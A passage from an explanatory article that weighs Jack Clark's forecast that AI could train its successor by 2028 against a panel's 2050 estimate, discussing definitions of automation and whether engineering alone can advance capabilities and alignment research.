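Some of the dispute is about what counts as automation. Suppose that in 2028 an agent designs a processor overnight, but the company's engineers take six months to decide whether they trust the design, and the first chips come back from the factory several months after that. The company has automated the design work by a standard like Clark's, which is based on what AI can do unaided. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan would point out, also correctly, that customers received the chip only slightly sooner.

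For the same reason, Clark's forecast of 2028 and the panel's forecast of 2050 can both be right. A model that trains its successor doesn't have to outperform lawyers and managers, or be cheap enough to sell. Nvidia's Bill Dally thinks chip design without human input is a long way off, but he was talking about complete GPUs. Agents could do most of the work on a GPU before they could do all of it.

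Two disagreements would remain even if everyone used the same definitions. Clark thinks engineering makes up most of AI research, so agents that rarely have good ideas can still advance it. Kirgis and colleagues found that good engineering was of little use when the agent could not tell which experiments were worth running. They may both be right about different kinds of research. Making an existing type of model larger and more efficient is mostly engineering, with a clear way to score progress, whereas much alignment research begins with a vague worry and no way to score progress. If so, AI companies could automate work on capabilities well before work on safety.

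The other disagreement is about whether general models will also get better at open-ended work as they improve. There is little evidence, and it goes out of date quickly. Kirgis and colleagues tested models that companies have already replaced, and they plan to repeat the experiment with newer ones, including Opus 5 and Fable 5, on a larger set of papers. Clark says that if no model can train its successor by the end of 2028, he will conclude that the current approach to AI has a fundamental deficiency that only human invention can fix.
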